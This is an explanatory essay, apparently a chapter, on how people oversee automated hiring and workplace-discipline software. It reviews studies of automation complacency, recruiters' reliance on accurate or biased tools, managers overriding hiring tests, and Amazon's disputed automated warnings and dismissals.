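Engineers and psychologists encountered the same difficulty in factories and aircraft long before employers used software to sift applications. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes industrial plants where an automatic system ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. The company had installed the system because it did the job better than the operator, yet the operator was expected to monitor whether the system was working properly. Bainbridge asked how the operator could know which of the system's decisions to accept if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

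Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She expected operators to monitor a system poorly if it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not solve this, she argued, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Recruiters who are asked to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this application" can likewise do so without reading the application.

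The half-hour limit does not apply directly to recruiters. An operator watches a constantly changing screen for a rare event, while a recruiter works on separate cases and can open each one whenever she likes. On the other hand, a plant in trouble usually shows visible symptoms eventually.

Bainbridge drew on other people's research and ran no experiment of her own. Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and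 switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. This does not fit Nadia's sum very neatly, because the sum depends on how often a tool fails, and the constant group included people with a poor routine. Perhaps people settle into a habit with any tool that behaves the same way for long enough, and a change breaks the habit.

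The result changed when Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks. People who only had to monitor the routine detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So the tool's reliability did not cause the lapses by itself; they appeared when people had other tasks as well. A recruiter who also schedules interviews and answers candidates' emails may be prone to the same lapses. This suggests that an employer should look at an inattentive reviewer's other duties before blaming her.

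The later review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It attributes complacency mainly to attention rather than to a calculation like Nadia's. If reviewers choose to skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, an employer can change the incentives. If their attention drifts without any decision on their part, a bonus for accuracy may do little, and fewer competing tasks may help more. The flight simulator experiment supports the attention explanation, but its volunteers had little to gain or lose, so it is a weak test of incentives. Both processes probably occur in most offices.

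### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who seldom judges cases herself may also get worse at it. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long time spent monitoring, because skills deteriorate without use. The knowledge needed for unusual situations develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, since people would rarely have to step in.

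A recruiter who has sifted CVs by hand for ten years knows what an applicant who "ran the stores" probably did all day, but a trainee who has only ever confirmed grades may not. If Nadia's chance of catching an error falls from 50% to 25%, a check is worth 0.3 minutes to her instead of 0.6, so she has even less reason to check and gets even less practice.

Surati and colleagues report such a loss of skill among recruiters, and say it was particularly severe among junior ones. A few of their interviewees had instead gained skills by using AI. The finding about juniors is plausible, but little direct testimony supports it. Of the 16 interviewees who gave their years of experience, only two had less than four.

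*The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a model of how much practice people need. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share h of the cases themselves:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the tool's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ is ten times γ (numbers chosen only for illustration), people must work a third of the cases when the tool fails 20% of the time and 83% when it fails 2% of the time. For radiology, where the tools are good, the share in the model is more than 90%.

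No employer would buy software to save time and then have its staff do 83% of the work by hand. That figure assumes that people learn only from cases in which the tool failed. *The Institutional Window* also considers the possibility that people learn from checking correct outputs. If they learn just as much from these as from failures, the required share in the example is 9%, however reliable the tool is. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much a recruiter learns from reading an application and agreeing with the software, and there seem to be no measurements of this.

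The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that overseeing a system wears down the abilities that oversight requires. If so, experienced recruiters who are moved into review jobs would lose the expertise that made them suitable. The size of the effect in recruitment is unknown.

### Dell'Acqua's model

The best-known study of complacency among recruiters is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022). It begins with a formal model of why a more precise machine can lead to worse decisions.

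In the model, an applicant is either good or not. The machine produces a signal s between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common for good applicants. The probability density of the signal is a·s^(a−1) for a good applicant and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for any other. The number a measures the machine's precision. At a = 1, any given signal is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the machine is useless. As a grows, the signals of good applicants cluster near 1 and those of the others near 0.

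The reviewer sees the signal and works out the posterior, which is the probability that the applicant is good given that signal. If good and bad applicants are equally common beforehand, the posterior is

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Reading the case always reveals the truth but takes effort, which subtracts an amount C between 0 and ½, so a reviewer who reads ends up with 1 − C. Following the machine takes no effort and is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The reviewer therefore reads only when P is between C and 1 − C, where the machine's answer is uncertain enough to justify the effort.

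That rule produces two cut-offs. The reviewer rejects without reading everyone whose signal is below

t = 1 / (1 + ((1−C)/C)^(1/(a−1)))

and accepts without reading everyone whose signal is above 1 − t. Errors occur only in these unread cases. A good applicant has a signal below t with probability t^a, and by symmetry a bad applicant has one above 1 − t with the same probability. The joint error of machine and reviewer is therefore t^a. For C = 0.2, which makes reading a case cost a fifth of what a correct decision is worth, the model gives these results:

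| Precision a | Machine alone is right | Cases the reviewer reads | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 | 82.3% | 39% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 1.2% |

When the machine is often wrong, the reviewer reads nearly everything and misses few errors. As the machine improves, she reads less, and at first the extra errors she misses outnumber those the machine no longer makes. Their combined error rate peaks at about 4.4%, when the machine alone is right about 80% of the time, and then falls.

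The reversal is small. The error rises by three percentage points from the best point on the left of the table to the peak. It rises only from 4.0% to 4.1% between a machine that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 85% of the time, the two levels Dell'Acqua went on to test. Whether it rises or falls between these two machines depends on how much effort reading takes (C). The error rises from 1.0% to 1.6% at C = 0.1, but falls from 9.0% to 7.1% at C = 0.3. The model shows that a reversal is possible, but gives little reason to expect a noticeable one between these two machines.

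The model also assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua adopts this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and argues that the basic tension would survive without it, although a useless machine would then no longer lead to perfect decisions. He acknowledges that the assumption also means algorithm aversion can never do harm in the model, because it only makes the reviewer read more, and reading always gives the right answer. The model leaves out a reviewer who overrides a machine that is more accurate than she is.

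### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test. This solved the problem of missing feedback, because he knew the right answer even for the applicants the recruiters turned down.

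He assigned the recruiters at random to work with no tool, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, a tool that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" tool that returned the true answer. The instructions stated how accurate the tool was. Everyone judged four applications without a tool and then eight under the assigned condition, and learned after each of these whether the decision had been correct. They received no feedback on the remaining 32, and the results include only these. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua had 5,184 decisions by 162 people.

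| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on the 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Advice followed | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |

(The figures for the tools add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average of the group without one.)

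Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a gap far too large to be due to chance. They also clicked open slightly more of each application, but that difference was not statistically significant.

"Falling asleep" is a doubtful description of this, though, because recruiters with the 85% tool spent almost as long on an application as recruiters with no tool. The 75% tool made recruiters slower, perhaps because they were more vigilant, or because they needed extra time to weigh their own opinion against advice they only partly trusted.

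The difference in accuracy is much less certain. On the yes-or-no decisions, the two groups were one percentage point apart, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the tools had the same effect (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua had also registered in advance another measure that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Scores range from 1 for a recruiter who is extremely confident and wrong to 10 for one who is extremely confident and right, with hesitant answers in between. Recruiters with the 75% tool scored 0.21 points higher on this scale (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). That is borderline evidence, and some of the gap may reflect how sure recruiters felt rather than whom they chose to invite, which is what affects applicants.

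Later summaries tend to drop this distinction. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a post from the HBS AI Institute at Dell'Acqua's own university, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the bad AI outperformed those with the good one, but doesn't mention the yes-or-no measure.

Recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better on both measures than recruiters with no tool, although neither difference was statistically significant. According to a passage in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or with none, but the comparison with no AI is wrong.

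The study also gives limited support to the idea that experience makes people more vigilant. Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the 75% tool came mainly from recruiters with considerable hiring experience, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), another study of recruiting, repeats this finding. On yes-or-no decisions, the 75% tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points among experienced recruiters and by 0.4 points among the others, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be equal.

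### Would the recruiters have done better asleep?

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, which quotes Mollick's passage, Jason Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74.4% of the time, over ten percentage points less than if they had followed it blindly. Those with the 75% tool barely improved on its accuracy. Collins argues that for simple prediction tasks like this one, employers should take recruiters out of the process instead of trying to keep them attentive.

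The results with the perfect tool support him. The instructions described it as correct in more than 99% of cases, and the recruiters had eight practice rounds to confirm that. They still rejected its advice about 15% of the time, and were wrong every time they did. This is algorithm aversion, or at least unjustified confidence in one's own judgement, which the model ruled out.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a different task. When participants had reason to care how they came across, they followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew the recommendations were 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

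The split between the recruiters' good and bad overrides is uncertain. With the 85% tool, they departed from the advice in 26 cases out of 100 and were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the tool, which implies that they corrected roughly 8 errors and spoiled 18 correct recommendations. The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that they corrected 24 of its 25 errors and spoiled 23 correct recommendations. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are very unlikely to have corrected nearly all of the tool's errors, so the published figures for following advice may measure something slightly different from simple agreement.

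Collins's conclusion holds for Dell'Acqua's task. The recruiters had to guess a mathematics score from a CV, they had no relevant information that the tool lacked, and the tool's accuracy was known. Employers rarely know how accurate their software is for their own applicants, and recruiters can often find out things that the software has no field for, such as the reason for a career break. The more hiring differs from the experiment in these ways, the weaker the case for removing recruiters. But an employer that keeps recruiters because they can find out more needs evidence that they use this information well, and the experiment provides none.

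Collins also questions what caused the differences between the groups. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well", with "a few mistakes" on close calls, and the 75% tool as performing "well", with "some mistakes". The recruiters may have responded to these phrases rather than to the percentages. If so, an employer could keep its reviewers alert by describing a good tool more modestly. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to remain. Four years after the working paper came out, there appears to be no published replication.

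### Attention over weeks and months

Nadia's story takes place over days, but the experiments last an hour or two and give only hints of a decline. Dell'Acqua found that over the first 16 scored applications, recruiters with the 75% tool spent 12.5 seconds longer on each one than recruiters without a tool. Over the last 16, they spent 7.8 seconds longer. Their advantage in accuracy stayed the same, so they may have become more efficient rather than less careful. But that advantage did not grow, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that these recruiters learned to work better with their tool.

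There seems to be no research that follows the same reviewers for weeks or months. *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, notes that little is known about how the quality of oversight changes during ongoing interaction, especially when people stay involved and nothing prompts them to look more closely. They may keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details, which is hard to detect from outside.

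Long experience may not make reviewers worse. After six months Nadia might have stopped reading applications altogether, as her calculation would predict. She might instead have learned that the software handles two-column CVs and foreign qualifications badly, and now open only those applications. She would then check far fewer than in her first week and catch nearly as many errors. Her employer could not tell these two outcomes apart by counting the files she opens, and an hour-long experiment is too short for either to develop.

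## How a recommendation changes the judgement of someone who does look

Suppose Nadia's company shortens her queue and she goes back to reading every application. She still sees the software's output first, and it can change her decision in at least three ways.

A recommendation can give Nadia a starting point. On her own, she would have scored one applicant 72 out of 100. The software's score is 50, so she starts there, adds points for what she likes in the CV and stops at 62, which already feels generous. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the pass mark is 65, the applicant fails, even though Nadia read the whole CV and thought the software was too harsh.

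A recommendation can also affect which facts a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who opens Ruth's CV under the heading "reject" looks for what is wrong with it, and the fourteen months without a job are easy to find. The reviewer would probably have spent longer on Ruth's eleven years in hospital stores if the heading had been "invite to interview".

A recommendation can also break ties. Many applicants are too close to separate, so the reviewer takes the one the software recommends. This is reasonable in any single case, but the effect adds up. Suppose 40% of a recruiter's choices between a man and a woman are ties, and the software recommends the man in 80% of those. If she follows it in the ties and splits her other choices evenly, she picks the man 62% of the time (30% + 32%), although she never picks a weaker candidate.

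The hiring experiments mostly record what people chose and not how they decided, so they cannot separate the first two effects. They are more informative about ties.

### Equal candidates and a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when the advice favours one race. They recruited 528 US residents online and collected 1,526 usable scenarios across 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as sales engineer, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

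In each scenario a participant had four minutes to read five CVs, all from men, and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified, with a CV written for a different occupation. ChatGPT had generated the work histories, and the researchers kept the four for each occupation that a separate panel had rated most alike. Names and memberships, such as in an Asian student union, signalled race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people of one race and one of the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority.

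Participants did the first of four scenarios without advice and the other three with simulated AI recommendations, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in a simulation, or favoured non-white candidates at those same rates. Severely biased advice recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. It either matched or contradicted the stereotype that links white people with high-status jobs and others with low-status ones.

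| Advice | High-status jobs: tool favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: tool favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, matching the stereotype | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
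| Severe, against the stereotype | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Wilson and colleagues describe the choices without advice as even, although the 41% figure for low-status jobs could reflect a modest preference. When the advice was biased, participants' choices shifted towards the tool's in both directions. A few comparisons involving moderate bias are not statistically significant, but the results across the whole table make it very likely that the advice affected participants' choices.

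The 90% figure includes choices that participants would have made anyway. They chose a white majority 49% of the time without help, so severe advice changed the outcome in about 41 of every 100 scenarios.

The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, so everyone in the final data had read the CVs closely enough to avoid that candidate. The researchers also dropped 429 scenarios because the first participants had received recommendations in the wrong proportions.

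Some participants also underestimated how much the recommendations influenced them. Among those who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them, severe advice that matched the stereotype had moved choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe advice against it had moved them by 49. Perhaps they recognised and discounted the familiar bias but did not notice the unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirmation. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

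Half of the participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measured how strongly they associated race with status by timing how quickly they sorted words and pictures. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to make choices that went against the stereotype. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates over white candidates fell by 12.6%.

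That result is weaker than it sounds. The overall interaction between task order and job status was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so being reminded of stereotypes may have been enough to produce the effect. The effect also covers all the scenarios, including those without advice, which suggests that the test changed whom people preferred. There is no clear sign that it made them rely less on the tool.

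The main limit of the experiment is that the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the tool without choosing a worse candidate. The advice was also simulated, nobody got or lost a job, and most participants were not recruiters. All of this probably made it easier to go along with the tool. The results are strong evidence that a biased tool can decide ties, and many applications for ordinary jobs are close to ties. The experiment did not test whether people would follow the tool when it recommended a clearly worse candidate.

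### When one candidate is clearly better

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) showed 694 French professionals involved in recruitment a job description for an HR manager and two CVs, one that matched the description exactly and one that was noticeably less suitable. Some participants received no advice. Others read a recommendation for either the right or the wrong candidate, from the head of a recruitment agency or from a fictional algorithm called HR Predict. Participants then ranked the two CVs and rated each on a 10-point scale.

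The recruiters trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about half a point on a nine-point scale. This fits earlier research, which found that people distrust algorithms for tasks that seem to call for human judgement. The recruiters' ratings of the CVs did not follow the same pattern. The figures below, from the published regression, are the suitable CV's average lead in rating over the other one.

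| Advice | Lead of the suitable CV |
|---|---|
| None | +0.54 |
| Human expert, right | +0.77 |
| Human expert, wrong | +0.32 |
| Algorithm, right | +0.63 |
| Algorithm, wrong | −0.20 |

Participants who received wrong advice from the algorithm slightly preferred the unsuitable candidate. That candidate's lead of 0.20 could easily be chance, but the drop of 0.74 in the suitable candidate's lead, compared with no advice, is much harder to attribute to chance. Wrong advice from a person had a smaller effect, even though recruiters said they trusted people more. The statistical test of that difference was inconclusive, so the study does not firmly establish that errors matter more when they come from an algorithm.

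Correct advice from the algorithm added only 0.09 to the lead in ratings, while wrong advice took away 0.74. By this measure, the algorithm would have to be right about 89% of the time to match having no advice, compared with 49% for the human expert. The margins of error are wide and a lead in ratings is not the same as a correct hire, so neither percentage should be taken as a threshold for real tools. Still, an evaluation that only counts how often a tool is right would not show that its wrong advice can hurt more than its correct advice helps.

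Participants had to answer questions about the differences between the two CVs before making their final choice, so they, too, had looked at the CVs. They rated the algorithm's wrong advice as almost as trustworthy as its correct advice. The difference between the CVs may not have been obvious, though. In a pilot, only 62.5% of professionals ranked the suitable candidate first without advice, which suggests that many participants were unsure enough for a recommendation to sway them.

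### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that seems to contradict both of these. The researchers recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The HR professionals chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and earned money according to how many sums their choice had done correctly. The bankers chose whom to lend to and earned whatever the borrower had decided to pay back.

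A third of the participants worked alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that did. It strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants paid little attention to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. But that comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same pool of applicants.

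The advice still changed whom participants chose. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that recruiters working alone choose the woman over the man in 53 of 100 pairs, and a biased tool changes their choice from the woman to the man in 6 of those pairs. Their other 94 decisions are the same as they would have been without the tool, so they seem to ignore it, but the women's share has fallen from 53% to 47%. This may be why the Commission's own summaries give such different impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

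Several things may explain why these professionals resisted advice that Wilson's participants followed. They had money at stake, they had a warning about the generic AI, and their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. Before they saw any applicants, they had also stated which characteristics mattered to them, and the researchers showed them a table of their answers, which gave them a starting point of their own. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

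People's own preferences influenced decisions as much with AI as without it, so resisting the AI's recommendations did not make the decisions fair. Italians and Germans tended to say that they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Independent judgement can therefore fail as a safeguard, for example when a reviewer overrides a fair tool to hire a compatriot.

### Recruiters on a real platform

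Outside the laboratory, recruiters can often look beyond the candidates the software suggests. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of the two researchers works. For each vacancy, recruiters saw a list of 100 recommended candidates. They could use or skip the list, and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves.

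The researchers measured gender balance as the rate at which women in the database were selected divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the candidates at the top of the software's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and searched by hand, and 0.85 for those who used the list and then searched. In that last group, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates taken from the list and 0.88 for those found afterwards.

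The recruiters did not simply copy the imbalance in the recommendations. They viewed more than 100 people per vacancy and contacted about 23, which gave them much more freedom than participants who had to choose three out of five. They were also choosing whom to approach about a job, which leaves more room for marginal candidates than choosing a final shortlist does.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* concludes that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". This is doubtful. The averages for combined and manual search differ by 0.041, although the text gives the gap as 0.063. More important, recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list, and the published averages imply a ratio of about 0.68 where they skipped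 it. If the skipped vacancies were in fields with fewer women, that alone could explain much of the gap between combined and manual search.

The ratio compares all the women and men in the database, not just those qualified for each job. It also measures only gender balance, and Jobindex does not know which of the contacted candidates were hired, so nobody can tell from these data whether the recruiters found better people than the software did.

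### The control that recruiters believe they have

The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed believed they kept the final say. One recruitment director said his team did not use AI to make "real decisions in hiring". The recruiters' descriptions of their work make these claims harder to accept.

A recruiter whose AI agent screens CVs said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it to. Another said she did not need to double-check the candidates her filter removed. A third uses software to summarise his interviews and passes the summaries to the hiring manager. The full transcripts are available, but he said people very rarely look at them.

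These recruiters can reject anything the software produces, but that is different from reaching an independent view. The director who said that AI made no real decisions uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview themes, questions and a scoring rubric, which he said need little further work. Even if his interviewers assess every candidate carefully and never look at a recommendation, the software has influenced what they ask and what counts as a good answer.

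Some of the recruiters had come to distrust polished applications and CVs that matched the job perfectly, because candidates use AI too. They relied instead on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks", or on whether someone would fit the company's culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for bias. The interviews suggest that recruiters may accept the software's summary of the facts and then override its conclusion on instinct, which is nearly the opposite of a useful division of labour.

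### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best field evidence on whether such overrides help comes from an older and simpler tool. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and responses to job scenarios. Based on the answers, an algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked.

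The test itself seems to have worked. It reached different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. (An earlier draft put the gain at about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.)

To study overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired a yellow and not a green, or a red and not a yellow or green. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose five greens and three yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Four greens remain, so there are four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have produced ten, the maximum, so her exception rate is 40%. The average across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%.

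A manager who makes an exception may know something that the test does not measure, perhaps because the applicant was impressive in an interview, or she may be biased or simply wrong. The researchers found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they faced similar pools of applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew more, those who made many should have ended up with better hires.

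The 2015 draft also looks at cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant ahead of available greens, then hired those greens later for other openings. If she had noticed a real weakness in the greens, they should have done worse than the yellow. They stayed about 8% longer, according to Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication for insurers. That is roughly a week, given a median stay of about three months. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the greens hired later may have been the best of those she had passed over.

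Hoffman and colleagues could see hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would therefore appear to have overruled the test. Firms with unattractive jobs would have more refusals and also lose staff faster, which could produce the same pattern without any bad judgement. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this problem, but nobody randomly assigned managers more or less discretion. They kept the conclusion in the version they published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. It concerns managers' overrides on average, and some overrides were surely good.

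Job tenure is a sensible measure here because these firms lose money when people leave quickly. One in six workers left within a month, and new staff spent their first weeks in paid training. Firms also have tenure records for everyone they hire, and those records do not depend on a manager's opinion.

Tenure is a much weaker measure of how well people worked, because it also depends on what other offers they had. An excellent worker may leave for a better job. In these data, green workers stayed 12 days longer on average than yellow workers, who stayed 18 days longer than red workers, but all three groups had about the same output per hour. The company that sold the test advertised it as a way to reduce turnover, so the test was most likely to beat the managers on tenure.

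Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether managers might have accepted shorter tenure to get faster workers. They had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions brought higher productivity. They could not check for accuracy, helpfulness to customers or usefulness to colleagues.

### When an override improves the decision

When a yes-or-no recommendation and a reviewer disagree, one of them is right. If the reviewer overrides the tool every time she disagrees, the final decisions are all her own and are as accurate as she would be alone. If she is less accurate than the tool, her overrides lower accuracy, as they did when recruiters rejected advice from Dell'Acqua's perfect tool. Her overrides improve on the tool's accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

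A recruiter has a better chance of correcting the software if she has information it lacks. By phoning Ruth, she can learn that Ruth has booked her forklift test and spent the fourteen months caring for her father. A recruiter who reads only the parsed fields the software used is giving a second opinion on the same evidence. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study similarly saw their value in being able to assess a candidate's particular situation. But different information is not enough to ensure better decisions. The managers in *Discretion in Hiring* had interviews and CVs, and their exceptions still did harm on average.

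The benefit of adding a reviewer also depends on whether her mistakes differ from the tool's. Suppose the tool is right in 850 cases out of 1,000 and the reviewer, on her own, in 750. If their errors are unrelated, she would be right in about 112 of the 150 cases that the tool gets wrong. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would then be right in 96% of cases. If she fails wherever the tool fails, the best they can do together is 85%. A reviewer who works from the tool's summary or scores candidates against its rubric will tend to share its mistakes.

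A reviewer can't always know whether to trust the tool or her own judgement, so she needs some sign of which cases the tool is more likely to get wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applications have an unusual layout or a foreign qualification, and the tool is right in only 110 of them. If the reviewer decides those 200 herself, with her usual accuracy of 75%, she gets 150 right. The tool is right in 740 of the other 800, so together they reach 89%, compared with 85% if the tool decided all 1,000 and 75% if she did.

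Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for more guidance on when to override the tool's recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Some tools already provide a rough signal, such as the "unable to score" label in Workday's software. A recruiter who phones the applicants with that label would have new information and a good reason to distrust the tool, but she would still miss the people to whom the software had given a confident but wrong score.

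## How software disciplines and dismisses workers

A manager can correct a tool's mistakes more easily than a recruiter can, because she knows the worker and can ask him what happened. How much this helps depends on when she hears about the problem and how free she is to accept his explanation.

### From a scan to a dismissal

The warehouse worker who spent two days training a new starter, here called Tomasz, works a 40-hour week. He picks items for 24 hours at the target rate of 100 an hour and trains his colleague for the other 16. The software divides his 2,400 items by all 40 hours, reports a rate of 60 an hour and drafts a warning. At this company, three warnings in a year lead to dismissal.

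| Step | What the software does | How a manager could correct it | What she has in front of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Counts 2,400 items in 40 hours | Record the 16 hours as training | Nothing, unless she checks the log |
| Comparison | Sets 60 an hour against a target of 100 | Excuse the week or change the target | A rate and perhaps a rank |
| Warning | Drafts a letter | Ask Tomasz, then withdraw the letter | The rate, and his explanation if she asks |
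| Dismissal | Counts three warnings | Reopen the earlier warnings | Three letters on file |

The first correction takes a minute. By the last step, the manager may be someone in another office who has never met Tomasz, and the three warning letters look to her like separate pieces of evidence. If each warning had a 10% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in 1,000. But if Tomasz trains new starters every few months and nobody records the hours, all three are wrong for the same reason. She can find this out only by re-examining the earlier weeks.

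His supervisor also has little to gain from checking. She loses almost nothing if she signs a wrongful warning, and similar reasoning led Nadia to stop reading applications. Excusing a slow week may even count against her if her own boss judges her by the team's output.

### Amazon's warehouses

The best-known example became public in 2019, when The Verge, a technology news site, obtained documents from a case before the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices. In a September 2018 letter, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its software issued warnings and dismissals for poor productivity or quality "without input from supervisors". According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse, or about 10% of its staff, for inefficiency in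 roughly a year.

Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, and said that managers could intervene. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the lawyer had written that managers checked workers' reasons for being away from their stations and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. But she also wrote that after several warnings, the system ended the worker's employment automatically. Amazon said she was wrong about the system's power to decide and that it was correcting the record with the Board.

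The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the last step was automatic or a recommendation that a manager had to approve. Neither published figures on how often managers stopped a warning or a dismissal. The 300 dismissals show that the system had serious consequences, but without those figures it is unclear how many were mistakes.

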